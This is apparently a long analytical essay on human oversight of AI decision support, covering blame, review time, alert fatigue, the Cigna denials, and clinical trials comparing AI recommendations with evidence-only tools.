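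California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025 that define human involvement more concretely. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply. The person involved must know how to interpret the technology's output, review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The caseworker lacks that authority and the manager reviewed nothing, so neither meets the definition. The surgeon would meet it if she understood the tool's output and considered it alongside her own examination.

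The definition of human involvement also matters in employment because of California's 2026 law on firing workers by AI alone. A ban on purely automated firing protects workers very little if signing the AI's decision without reading it counts as a human decision.

These rules mostly concern a person's authority and her ability to assess the output. The consequences she faces depend more on her employer, her professional regulator and the courts. Because of this division, an organization can comply with the rules on paper while the wrong person still gets the blame.

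### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The caseworker with her single button is a clear example.

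There is some evidence that working with an AI increases the blame a human receives. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that after a bad outcome, people held a human more responsible when her teammate was an AI than when it was another human. The paper proposes that this happens because of how much autonomy people attribute to each teammate. If they see the AI as a tool, they see the human as the only one who could have chosen differently.

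Other research makes the pattern less certain. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both had made an error, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. In survey experiments with three representative US samples, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy found no support for the fear that a judge who departs from an algorithm's advice will be blamed more if the decision turns out badly. That is reassuring about public opinion, but an employee may worry more about her manager's opinion.

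The person at the controls may feel less responsible than others think she is. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that an interface, particularly in a military system, can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the effects of their actions. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants who had only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than other participants did, but they did not hold the AI's developer significantly more responsible. An organisation with such a system could find that the public holds the operator responsible for a decision she doesn't feel she made.

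Evaluative AI could make this worse. A company whose tool makes a wrong recommendation has to explain it, but a company that sells evaluative AI can say that its software never gave an answer. Such a tool could mislead almost any doctor about a melanoma, as the evidence in the house-price experiment misled everyone about one house. The doctor who made the error could still take all the blame, because the notes would show that she had chosen freely.

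The remedy is to keep the evidence the tool displayed, along with the software version. A reviewer could then show the same display to other doctors and see whether it misled them too. Hospitals could also write contracts that treat seriously misleading evidence as a product fault, as they might treat a wrong recommendation.

Some operators do deserve part of the blame. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulation in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although their cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. The pilots had the information and authority to avoid the error. But the difference in error rates shows that the checklist's design made it much more likely, so blaming only the pilots would leave the main cause in place.

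Jovchevski and colleagues would not apply the term automation bias to someone with an unreasonable workload. Workload is also a sensible test for the manager with 200 dismissals. He was negligent if he had a week and didn't bother to read the files. But if the company gave him only an hour, it should answer for the result, because nobody could have done the review properly in that time.

### When oversight legitimises a flawed tool

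Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, thinks the oversight rules themselves are the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveys 41 policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They cannot reliably tell good advice from bad, and when they intervene, they often fail to correct the algorithm's mistakes. The policies then do harm by making a faulty or controversial tool seem acceptable. For example, an agency can answer any complaint about its fraud score by pointing out that a human makes the final decision.

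Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. If the agency couldn't show that caseworkers catch the score's errors, it couldn't count the caseworkers as a safeguard.

Legal demands for better oversight answer Green only in part. California's definition would exclude the caseworker, and Article 14 requires people to be able to override a high-risk system. A rule can give someone authority and training, but it can't guarantee that she will notice a wrong score. Faas and colleagues also question whether the law should require human oversight where it adds little to performance, because people in their experiment made better decisions only when the AI left them a single action. Whether human judgement makes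 decisions less accurate depends on how the person and the tool compare.

A stronger reply is that a human caseworker can be valuable even if she rarely catches the machine's errors. A family that loses its benefits may want someone who will listen to its side, explain the decision and change it if the family is right. The caseworker may also learn facts that were missing from the data. These are good reasons for the agency to employ an accountable caseworker, but they don't justify continuing to use a bad fraud score.

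Evaluative AI offers another possible reply, because it changes the person's task from checking the machine's answer to forming her own with the help of its evidence. Research on people's failure to oversee recommendations may therefore apply less directly. But evaluative AI could make a flawed model seem even more legitimate than recommendations do, since a hospital could truthfully say that its doctors make every diagnosis themselves. Their freedom to choose does little to protect patients if the model's evidence is biased.

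Green's demand for proof is therefore reasonable for evaluative AI too. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* suggests testing whether people can still detect a model's failures after repeated exposure to it, and whether they can use their override rights in practice. A hospital could include misleading evidence in some test cases and count how often doctors still reach the right diagnosis. If they usually follow the misleading evidence, the hospital shouldn't present their judgement as a safeguard against the tool's mistakes.

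## How often the decision comes and how long there is to make it

A manager with 200 dismissals to sign has 18 seconds for each if the company gives him an hour, and 12 minutes if it gives him a 40-hour week. The time he has for each decision changes, but how often he makes that kind of decision does not. Miller combines frequency and time when he recommends evaluative AI for "low frequency decision making where the decision maker has time to explore options". The two often go together, since someone with few decisions to make can usually spend longer on each, but there are many exceptions.

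| | Time to explore | Little time |
|---|---|---|
| Rare for the person | A patient decides whether to have a major operation planned for next month | An officer decides whether a missile warning is real |
| Frequent for the person | A planning officer decides on building applications, with weeks for each | A triage nurse decides which emergency patient a doctor should see first |

Miller's sentence applies to the patient but not to the nurse. It is harder to say whether it applies to the planning officer or the missile officer, because each fits only half of the description.

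A decision can also be rare for the person but common in the data. The patient will probably face this operation once, while hospitals may have records of thousands. Conversely, a specialist at a national centre for a rare disease may treat it every week, although only a few hundred recorded cases exist. How often the person decides affects her workload and experience, and the number of recorded cases affects how good the tool's evidence can be.

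### What repetition costs

Suppose a claims assessor handles 300 cases in an eight-hour day, which gives her 96 seconds for each. If reading the evidence adds 20 seconds per case, the same 300 cases take an extra hour and 40 minutes. In eight hours she would finish about 248 and leave about 52 for the next day, when another 300 arrive.

But the benefit multiplies too. If 20 seconds of her time costs 33 cents and the evidence saves an average of 50 cents in errors, she gains by using it once and gains 300 times as much by using it all day. Frequency becomes a problem because her day has a fixed length, so the extra time has to come from other cases. Neglecting those may cost far more than her wages for that time.

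She could spend the extra time on the 30 hardest cases and rely on recommendations for the other 270. At 200 seconds each, the 30 would take an hour and 40 minutes. But the software would have to identify them. If it picks the cases where its model is least certain, it will miss the ones where the model is confident but wrong, as the model in the experiment by Le and colleagues was for three of the twelve houses.

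Frequent use also helps, because an assessor who reads weights of evidence every day will learn what they mean, while someone who opens the tool once a year may have to work it out again each time. Repetition can also be a reason to avoid recommendations. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, recommendations lowered people's evidence thresholds over the course of the task, and evidence alone did not.

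### Alert fatigue

Some of the best evidence on repeated decision support comes from medical records software, which interrupts doctors with warnings about problems such as a possible drug allergy. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a study from January 2026, notes that doctors can override more than 90% of such alerts. After many false alarms, overriding can become a habit, and doctors then miss the warnings that could prevent harm, a problem known as alert fatigue.

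Two common explanations for alert fatigue are overload, where people get more information than they have time to sort, and desensitisation, where people respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for both in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted about a fifth of them.

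The chance that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference. Clinicians' responses to six newly introduced reminders also did not decline over time, although desensitisation would predict a decline.

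These results count against the simplest argument for low frequency, that people stop paying attention after making the same kind of decision many times. The amount of information per decision and the repetition of that information seem to matter more. However, the data are observational, and clinicians who receive many reminders per visit may differ in other ways. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so people do seem to respond less to some alerts over time.

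Overriding an alert isn't necessarily a mistake. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, an October 2026 review, points out that the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may know of an exception. But the problem has outlasted the software of the early 2010s. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, another 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse.

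People can choose when to open evaluative AI, unlike an alert, so they should be less likely to dismiss it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study published in February 2026, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. One participant felt no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them, which shows that a lack of complaints is a poor sign that a tool is useful.

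A tool that lists six findings for each of seven diagnoses gives a dermatologist 42 items to consider, and many will be the same for the next patient. A busy doctor might soon stop reading them. The tool could first show what is unusual about this patient, as long as the doctor can still open the rest.

### Reviews that last seconds

When an organisation has a large enough queue, its reviewers may spend almost no time per case. Citing internal records, the US news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged tests that did not match the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

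One patient had persistent bone pain, and a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and Cigna upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer found the test justified seven months after he took it. Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal such denials.

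Cigna disputes this account. It describes the software as a simple code-matching tool that doesn't use AI, covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It says that nobody goes without care, because the review happens after treatment, and that its medical directors review claims whose codes don't match. In its statement, Cigna does not say how long those reviews take.

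The Cigna figures show how little time a person may spend on a decision when software has prepared the answer, though the software was not evaluative AI and, according to Cigna, not AI of any kind. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At twenty seconds each, they would take about 1,670 hours, or five doctors working full-time for two months. At four minutes each, they would take 20,000 hours, or about sixty doctors working full-time for the same two months.

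Cigna set a target of four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to ProPublica reporting reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. Some medical directors reportedly complained that they could not do a good job in that time.

The vitamin D claim was not urgent, since the patient had already had his test. The insurer set the time available through its staffing and targets, so "time to explore" can depend on an employer's choices as much as on the decision itself. Evaluative AI would have made no difference, because a doctor can read perhaps five words of evidence in 1.2 seconds, and her signature gives her only nominal control.

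The stakes limit what an employer can sensibly spend on a decision. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of these tests. Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. If a proper review costs more than it could save, paying the claim is better than claiming to have reviewed it without properly doing so.

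### Little feedback and little data

A person who rarely makes a particular kind of decision may have time to study it, but she has had little chance to learn from earlier ones. This is a serious objection to Miller's preference for low frequency, because that preference conflicts with his own defence of intuition. He cites a 2021 article by Schulze and Hertwig, who argue that many biases in psychology experiments arise partly because participants read a description and make a single judgement. Those biases are less common when people can practise, get feedback and gather information for themselves. A rare decision is more like the single judgement in those experiments.

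*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein to make the point that years of experience can make intuition a valuable way to recognise patterns, but biases often affect even an expert's intuition. Someone facing a decision for the first time has the biases without the experience. A family doctor who sees a melanoma every few years has few cases to learn from, and if she mistakes one for a mole, she may not find out until much later.

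The tool's evidence may be weak for the same reason. Suppose the tool has data on ten past cases of a rare condition. Three of those patients had a certain finding, which also appears in 10% of patients without the condition. The finding therefore seems three times as likely in patients with the condition, and the tool puts it in the "for" column.

With only ten cases, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65% (a 95% interval). The finding could be 6.5 times as likely in patients with the condition as in those without it, or only 0.7 times as likely, which would make it evidence against the condition. If 300 out of 1,000 past patients had the finding, the range would be just 2.7 to 3.3 times, but the bar on the doctor's screen would be the same length.

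One reply is that many decisions are rare only for the person making them. A family doctor sees few melanomas, but a model can be trained on thousands and show her which findings matter. Evaluative AI could be very useful to her, but so could a recommendation, because a model trained on far more cases may also be more accurate than she is.

When a rare decision also has few past cases in the data, say ten, a recommendation has to rely on the same ten cases as the evidence would. A tool that presents evidence could at least show how little data there is by displaying "3 of 10 past cases" beside a finding, so a doctor would know not to give it much weight. Neither a diagnosis alone nor an evidence bar without a case count would show this.

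Practice can make up for some of the missing experience. A pilot who never has an engine fire in flight can practice handling one dozens of times in a simulator, and a hospital could let doctors use the tool on old cases with known outcomes. This works only if the practice cases resemble the real ones.

Strategic choices are the hardest to practise. A company deciding whether to buy a particular competitor has no near-identical purchases to count. A language model can still write arguments for and against, but it has no frequencies to show how strong they are. The directors may wait years for the result, and they'll never learn what would have happened if they had decided differently, so it's very hard to tell whether the tool helped them.

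The planning officer has weeks for each application and enough past cases to learn from, so the number of decisions she makes is no reason to withhold evidence from her. Low frequency seems useful mostly as a rough sign that a person has time, so it is better to ask how much time they have.

### Deciding against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a valid but inferior one scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time and scored 0.70 on average.

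In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw no clock, while others saw two timers, one counting down the session and the other a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Some had no AI. Others saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation, either immediately or only after giving their own answer, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Another group saw a mixture.

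| | Score, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Over-reliance, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | not applicable |
| Recommendation first | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

Over-reliance here includes following the AI to an inferior medicine as well as a wrong one. It rose significantly under time pressure among people who saw the recommendation first. But these people were significantly faster than those who answered first, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. At these average speeds and scores, a person would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes with the recommendation first, 17 when answering first and 14 without AI. In a crowded emergency department, with real patients instead of aliens, the extra over-reliance might be worth accepting for the extra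 speed.

In an exploratory analysis, people under time pressure who tended to over-rely on the AI scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw its recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer first. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down. This suggests that a tool could delay its recommendation only when the case is hard and the person tends to over-rely on it, if it could identify both.

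In an earlier experiment with 159 people, timers appeared and disappeared every five minutes. People who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it disappeared. Giving people more time may therefore not be enough to slow them down if they have learned to hurry, as a doctor might after a morning of urgent cases.

Neither experiment included a group that saw evidence without a recommendation. But the drop from 0.66 to 0.51 among people without AI suggests that people using Miller's format could see a drop too, because they also have to reach their own answer.

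To test how time pressure affects experts, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimate and some explanation of it. In both sessions, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

Without AI, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3 when they faced a ten-second countdown. With AI, it was 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it, so experts with both AI and the countdown did slightly better on average than experts with neither. Experts also moved closer to the AI's estimate under the countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer, they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

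Time pressure did not make the AI mislead the experts more often. In about 7% of cases, with or without the countdown, an expert who had correctly judged whether tumour cells exceeded 25% switched to the wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but each average comes from only 19 cases. Rosbach and colleagues add that a countdown may not reproduce the time pressure pathologists usually face, which comes from having many cases.

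Research is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines. *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance, describes the evidence that it does as "robust" and lists seven studies. But Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people relied on automation less when time was critical.

Whether people see the AI's prediction before or after making their own decision may explain some of the disagreement about the effect of time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier experiments. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In the other, people decided first, and those with more time were more likely to change their decision and accept the AI's advice. People in a hurry may stay with whichever answer came first. *From 911 to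 Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance services, states that having enough time after AI advice reduces blind adherence, which fits the first experiment better than the second.

This is a problem for evaluative AI because the first answer a doctor encounters is usually her own. The tool would do little to stop her from fixating on that answer, although it would protect her from fixating on one supplied by the AI.

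Evidence doesn't always slow decisions down, however. Miller cites a 2013 study by Pfaff and colleagues in which visual displays for exploring options made decisions faster and more accurate. People can compare bars on a chart much faster than they can read paragraphs. They also seem to take more time when they have a reason to. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people using AI took significantly longer over their diagnoses when the researchers raised the stakes. But a doctor with a dying patient may not have extra time, even if she wants it.

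### Thirty seconds in a trauma room

Decisions in emergency medicine combine high stakes with very little time. Mastrianni and colleagues studied them with 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other trauma clinicians from six US health systems. Each watched 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice described each case for about a minute and a half, and the clinicians then had 30 seconds to finish answering.

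In three cases they had no AI. In three others, a screen collected the patient's vital signs and examination findings as they came in and marked abnormal vital signs. In the other six, the same screen also gave risk estimates and recommendations at the end of the description. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

When clinicians had both information and recommendations from AI, their odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI (95% interval 1.2 to 2.7). With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, which was not a significant difference (0.79 to 1.98). But the two kinds of support did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that adding recommendations improved decisions. Neither kind made clinicians slower.

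Recommendations also had little opportunity to help. In about a third of the decisions where the system had a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. After a correct recommendation, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 15 of 306 decisions.

Clinicians sometimes settled on an answer while the voice was still describing the case. Of these answers, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in those with information alone, even though the screens had given the same support up to that point. Some of this gap arises because the comparison leaves out clinicians who later corrected a mistake, but there were few of them. Chance may have contributed to the apparent advantage of recommendations.

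The information screen did not grade findings as evidence for or against a transfusion, so it was not evaluative AI. A screen that graded them might have helped more, but it might also have taken longer to read, and the clinicians gave about half of their first answers before they had heard the examination findings.

Eighteen clinicians considered the AI's recommendations, and some valued being made to stop and think when the AI's recommendation differed from their own judgement. Twelve ignored the recommendations. One junior surgeon worried that they would be afraid to go against the AI in a real emergency. Few had similar concerns about the information screen, which one called "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues think this trust is risky, because a summary can emphasise the wrong fact or leave out one that nobody has collected yet.

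They suggest a kind of evidence that suits emergencies better than a list of pros and cons. The tool could estimate how likely a missing piece of information is to change the decision, how long it would take to get and how the patient might change in the meantime. Waiting makes sense if

chance the information changes the decision × benefit if it does > harm from the delay

Suppose a scan takes ten minutes and has a 10% chance of changing the plan, which would then raise the child's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. Before counting the delay, the scan raises the chance of survival by two points on average. If each minute of delay lowers that chance by 0.1 points, waiting lowers it by one point and the team should wait. At 0.3 points a minute, waiting lowers it by three points and the team should act now. A team can use such an estimate in seconds, although the tool would need good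 data to produce it.

### What to use when there is no time

When a person can't examine the evidence, a recommendation is the most obvious fallback. It is quick to read, and in the alien experiment it let people work faster without a significant loss of accuracy. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of pilots choosing where to divert a flight, found that recommendations could speed up time-critical decisions by confirming a choice the pilot already favoured. Support centred on recommendations also led to more over-reliance. A recommendation therefore works best as a second opinion, but in a real emergency a person may not have formed her own opinion first.

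A shortlist takes a little more time. If a doctor needs ten seconds to look at the evidence for each diagnosis, seven diagnoses take 70 seconds and three take 30. A shortlist could therefore make evaluative AI possible in a trauma room where there isn't time for the full list. It would fail badly if it left out the right diagnosis, because a doctor with 30 seconds is unlikely to look for a fourth.

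The third fallback is a rule agreed in advance. A hospital could decide which combination of vital signs should trigger a transfusion, so that the team could act without debating it during the emergency. Writing such a rule is a rare, high-stakes decision for which the hospital's senior doctors are accountable, and they can take weeks over it, so it meets all of Miller's conditions even though the emergency does not. The doctors could use evaluative AI to examine the evidence on several possible rules, including cases where each would have done harm.

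Rules handle unforeseen cases poorly. Cigna's list of acceptable tests was also a rule agreed in advance, and Cigna used it to refuse coverage for a vitamin D test that proved the patient was deficient. A doctor with time to read the patient's file could have corrected that mistake, so a rule for frequent decisions needs someone to handle exceptions.

In an emergency, the person on the spot has to handle the exceptions too. Commanders could agree that an officer should never treat a missile warning as real based on a single sensor. The rule would protect against a faulty sensor, but it would delay the response to a real attack that only one sensor had detected. The commanders would have to weigh those two errors beforehand, with hardly any real attacks to learn from, and the officer would still need the authority to depart from the rule.

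## When the AI judges better than the person

A hospital that agrees on a transfusion rule in advance assumes the rule will usually do better than a doctor deciding in a hurry. Anyone who relies on an AI tool makes a similar assumption, yet Miller's four conditions don't cover it. The AI may be the better judge even when a decision is serious, rare and unhurried, and a doctor is fully accountable for it.

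When the AI judges better than the person, hiding its answer can cause errors. Suppose a tool is right about 95 lesions in every 100 and a family doctor is right about 80. Seeing the tool's evidence but not its answer, she improves to 88, which is still seven more errors than if she had always accepted the tool's answer. Those seven errors matter more as the stakes rise, so Miller's condition about stakes could favour giving only evidence where withholding the answer does the most harm.

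### Where the two formats change places

The house-price experiment can be used to estimate roughly how accurate a model must be before recommendations do better. This estimate extrapolates from the averages reported by Le and colleagues, who didn't make the calculation themselves. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, the lines below give the share of cases in which people follow a wrong prediction or depart from a right one. The first number in each line is the experiment's over-reliance rate, and the second is its under-reliance rate.

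recommendations: 0.739(1 − a) + 0.178a

evidence: 0.533(1 − a) + 0.244a

The two are equal when a is about 0.76. Below that, evidence does better, and above it, recommendations do.

| How often the model is right | Errors with recommendations | Errors with evidence | Errors if people always accept the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 39% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| 76% | 31% | 31% | 24% |
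| 90% | 23% | 27% | 10% |

The last column shows that once the model is right more than about two-thirds of the time, a person who accepted every answer would make fewer errors than people using either format.

The formulas also leave out people who reject a wrong prediction and then choose another wrong answer. Evidence leads people to reject more wrong predictions, so it produces more of these uncounted errors. If half of the people who rejected a wrong price band chose the other wrong one, the better format would switch at about 61% instead of 76%. With seven diagnoses to choose from, people have even more wrong answers left to choose after rejecting the first.

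Neither figure is a sound threshold for buying software. Both come from one task that lay people did once, with a model that was wrong half the time and no feedback after each house. People who learn that a tool is right nine times out of ten will probably follow it more, whichever format it uses. A better model should also produce evidence that points more clearly to the right answer, so under-reliance might fall with the evidence format too. I trust the direction more than the exact figures: the more often the AI is right, the more harm it does to hide its answer.

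### What people add to an AI

The final column of the table assumes that a person often makes an accurate AI worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance relative to the typical spread of scores (Hedges' g). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

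People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), though still much better than the person alone.

Two tasks with the same experimental design illustrate the difference. In one, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In the other, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI, while the AI alone was again right 73% of the time.

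The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so a hospital can't tell from its tool's accuracy alone whether doctors will add anything. It also needs to know how accurate its doctors are on the same cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves or the AI. If so, the specialists who can weigh evaluative AI's evidence well may need little help, while a family doctor who rarely sees a melanoma needs help but is badly placed to weigh that evidence.

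This comparison is across experiments, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the result. In over 95% of the systems, people received the AI's input and made the final decision themselves, and the AI models were older than the ones doctors use now. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference, so giving people more information may not solve the problem.

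Lack of practice may be part of the reason. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only ten in which at least some groups were told whether their answers were right. When people received explanations without this feedback, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better (g = 0.30), though the margin of error (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

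None of these experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the difference could have another cause. But feedback is a plausible explanation, because a doctor who never learns which lesions were cancerous can't find out when to trust the tool's evidence.

### Trials with doctors

In an early trial with GPT-4, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians who could use the model with physicians who had only conventional resources. Those with access to the model scored 2 percentage points higher, but the difference was not significant (95% interval −4 to 8). The model alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians.

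Some of the same researchers thought physicians might need a better way to work with the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 US physicians a custom version of GPT-4. The physician and the AI each assessed a written case, and the software then listed their diagnoses, showed which of them had proposed each one and summarised the evidence for and against it. This design is the closest to evaluative AI in these trials, though physicians also saw which diagnoses the AI preferred.

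Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's assessment and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from physicians using it. So a better design closed most of the gap between physicians and the AI, but physicians using the AI still didn't outperform it.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap with GPT-5. In the trial, 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, named up to three diagnoses for difficult written cases. Participants without AI included the right diagnosis 37% of the time. Those who answered first and then saw GPT-5's suggestion reached 58%, and GPT-5 alone reached 77%.

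Most of that remaining gap was under-reliance on the AI. In 178 cases, participants started with a wrong diagnosis and GPT-5 showed them the right one, but they corrected their answer in only 85. If doctors reject so many right answers when a tool states them outright, they could easily miss the same answers when a tool only gives evidence for them.

These trials probably exaggerate the AI's advantage in practice, because someone has already collected the relevant facts and written them down. In a 2026 review of clinical studies cited by Bentegeac and colleagues, language models outperformed people in only a third of head-to-head comparisons. The models won less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced.

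In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), doctors had to collect the facts themselves. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some of them an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 75% of consultations with the AI and 62% without it. Consultations with the AI took about 11% longer. Doctors in both groups could not use reference books or websites, which probably made the AI look more useful than it would be in a clinic. One author works for the company that makes the AI.

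*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) adds evidence from real patients, covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with a language-model tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than clinicians without it, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patient safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

These trials show that an answer from a good model usually helps doctors. None of them included a group of doctors who saw evidence without an answer, so they can't show how much of that help would remain if the tool gave only the evidence.

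### When the advice is wrong

Averages like these include the cases in which the AI was wrong. To isolate the harm from its mistakes, researchers have to plant errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

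Physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73%, compared with 85% for those given error-free ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 8 to 20). The flawed recommendations contained errors in only half the cases, so if the whole difference came from those cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the recommendations.

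Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

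Bentegeac and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after the participant saw a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. But those 69 appear to be all the initially right answers, including those GPT-5 also got right. The proportion of right answers that participants gave up when GPT-5 contradicted them could be well above one in 69.

The consultation experiment offers a better measure than most because the AI kept running in the background when doctors couldn't see it. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who didn't see it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 39% figure shows how often a doctor and an AI can make the same mistake independently, which the house-price experiment couldn't measure.

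Wrong advice is therefore a real risk, but the size of the risk depends on how often the advice is wrong. Planting errors in half the recommendations is a sensible way to measure the effect of an error, but it also reproduces the conditions under which evidence does better at the house-price rates. If a tool is wrong once in 20 cases, a loss of 28 points on each flawed case would average 1.4 points across all cases, and the gains from the other 19 could easily outweigh it.

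Designers can also warn people about doubtful advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings of the advice by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). A coloured light takes a second to read, so it is a quick alternative to a full list of pros and cons, but it will fail when all the models share a misconception.

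### Reasons to show evidence anyway

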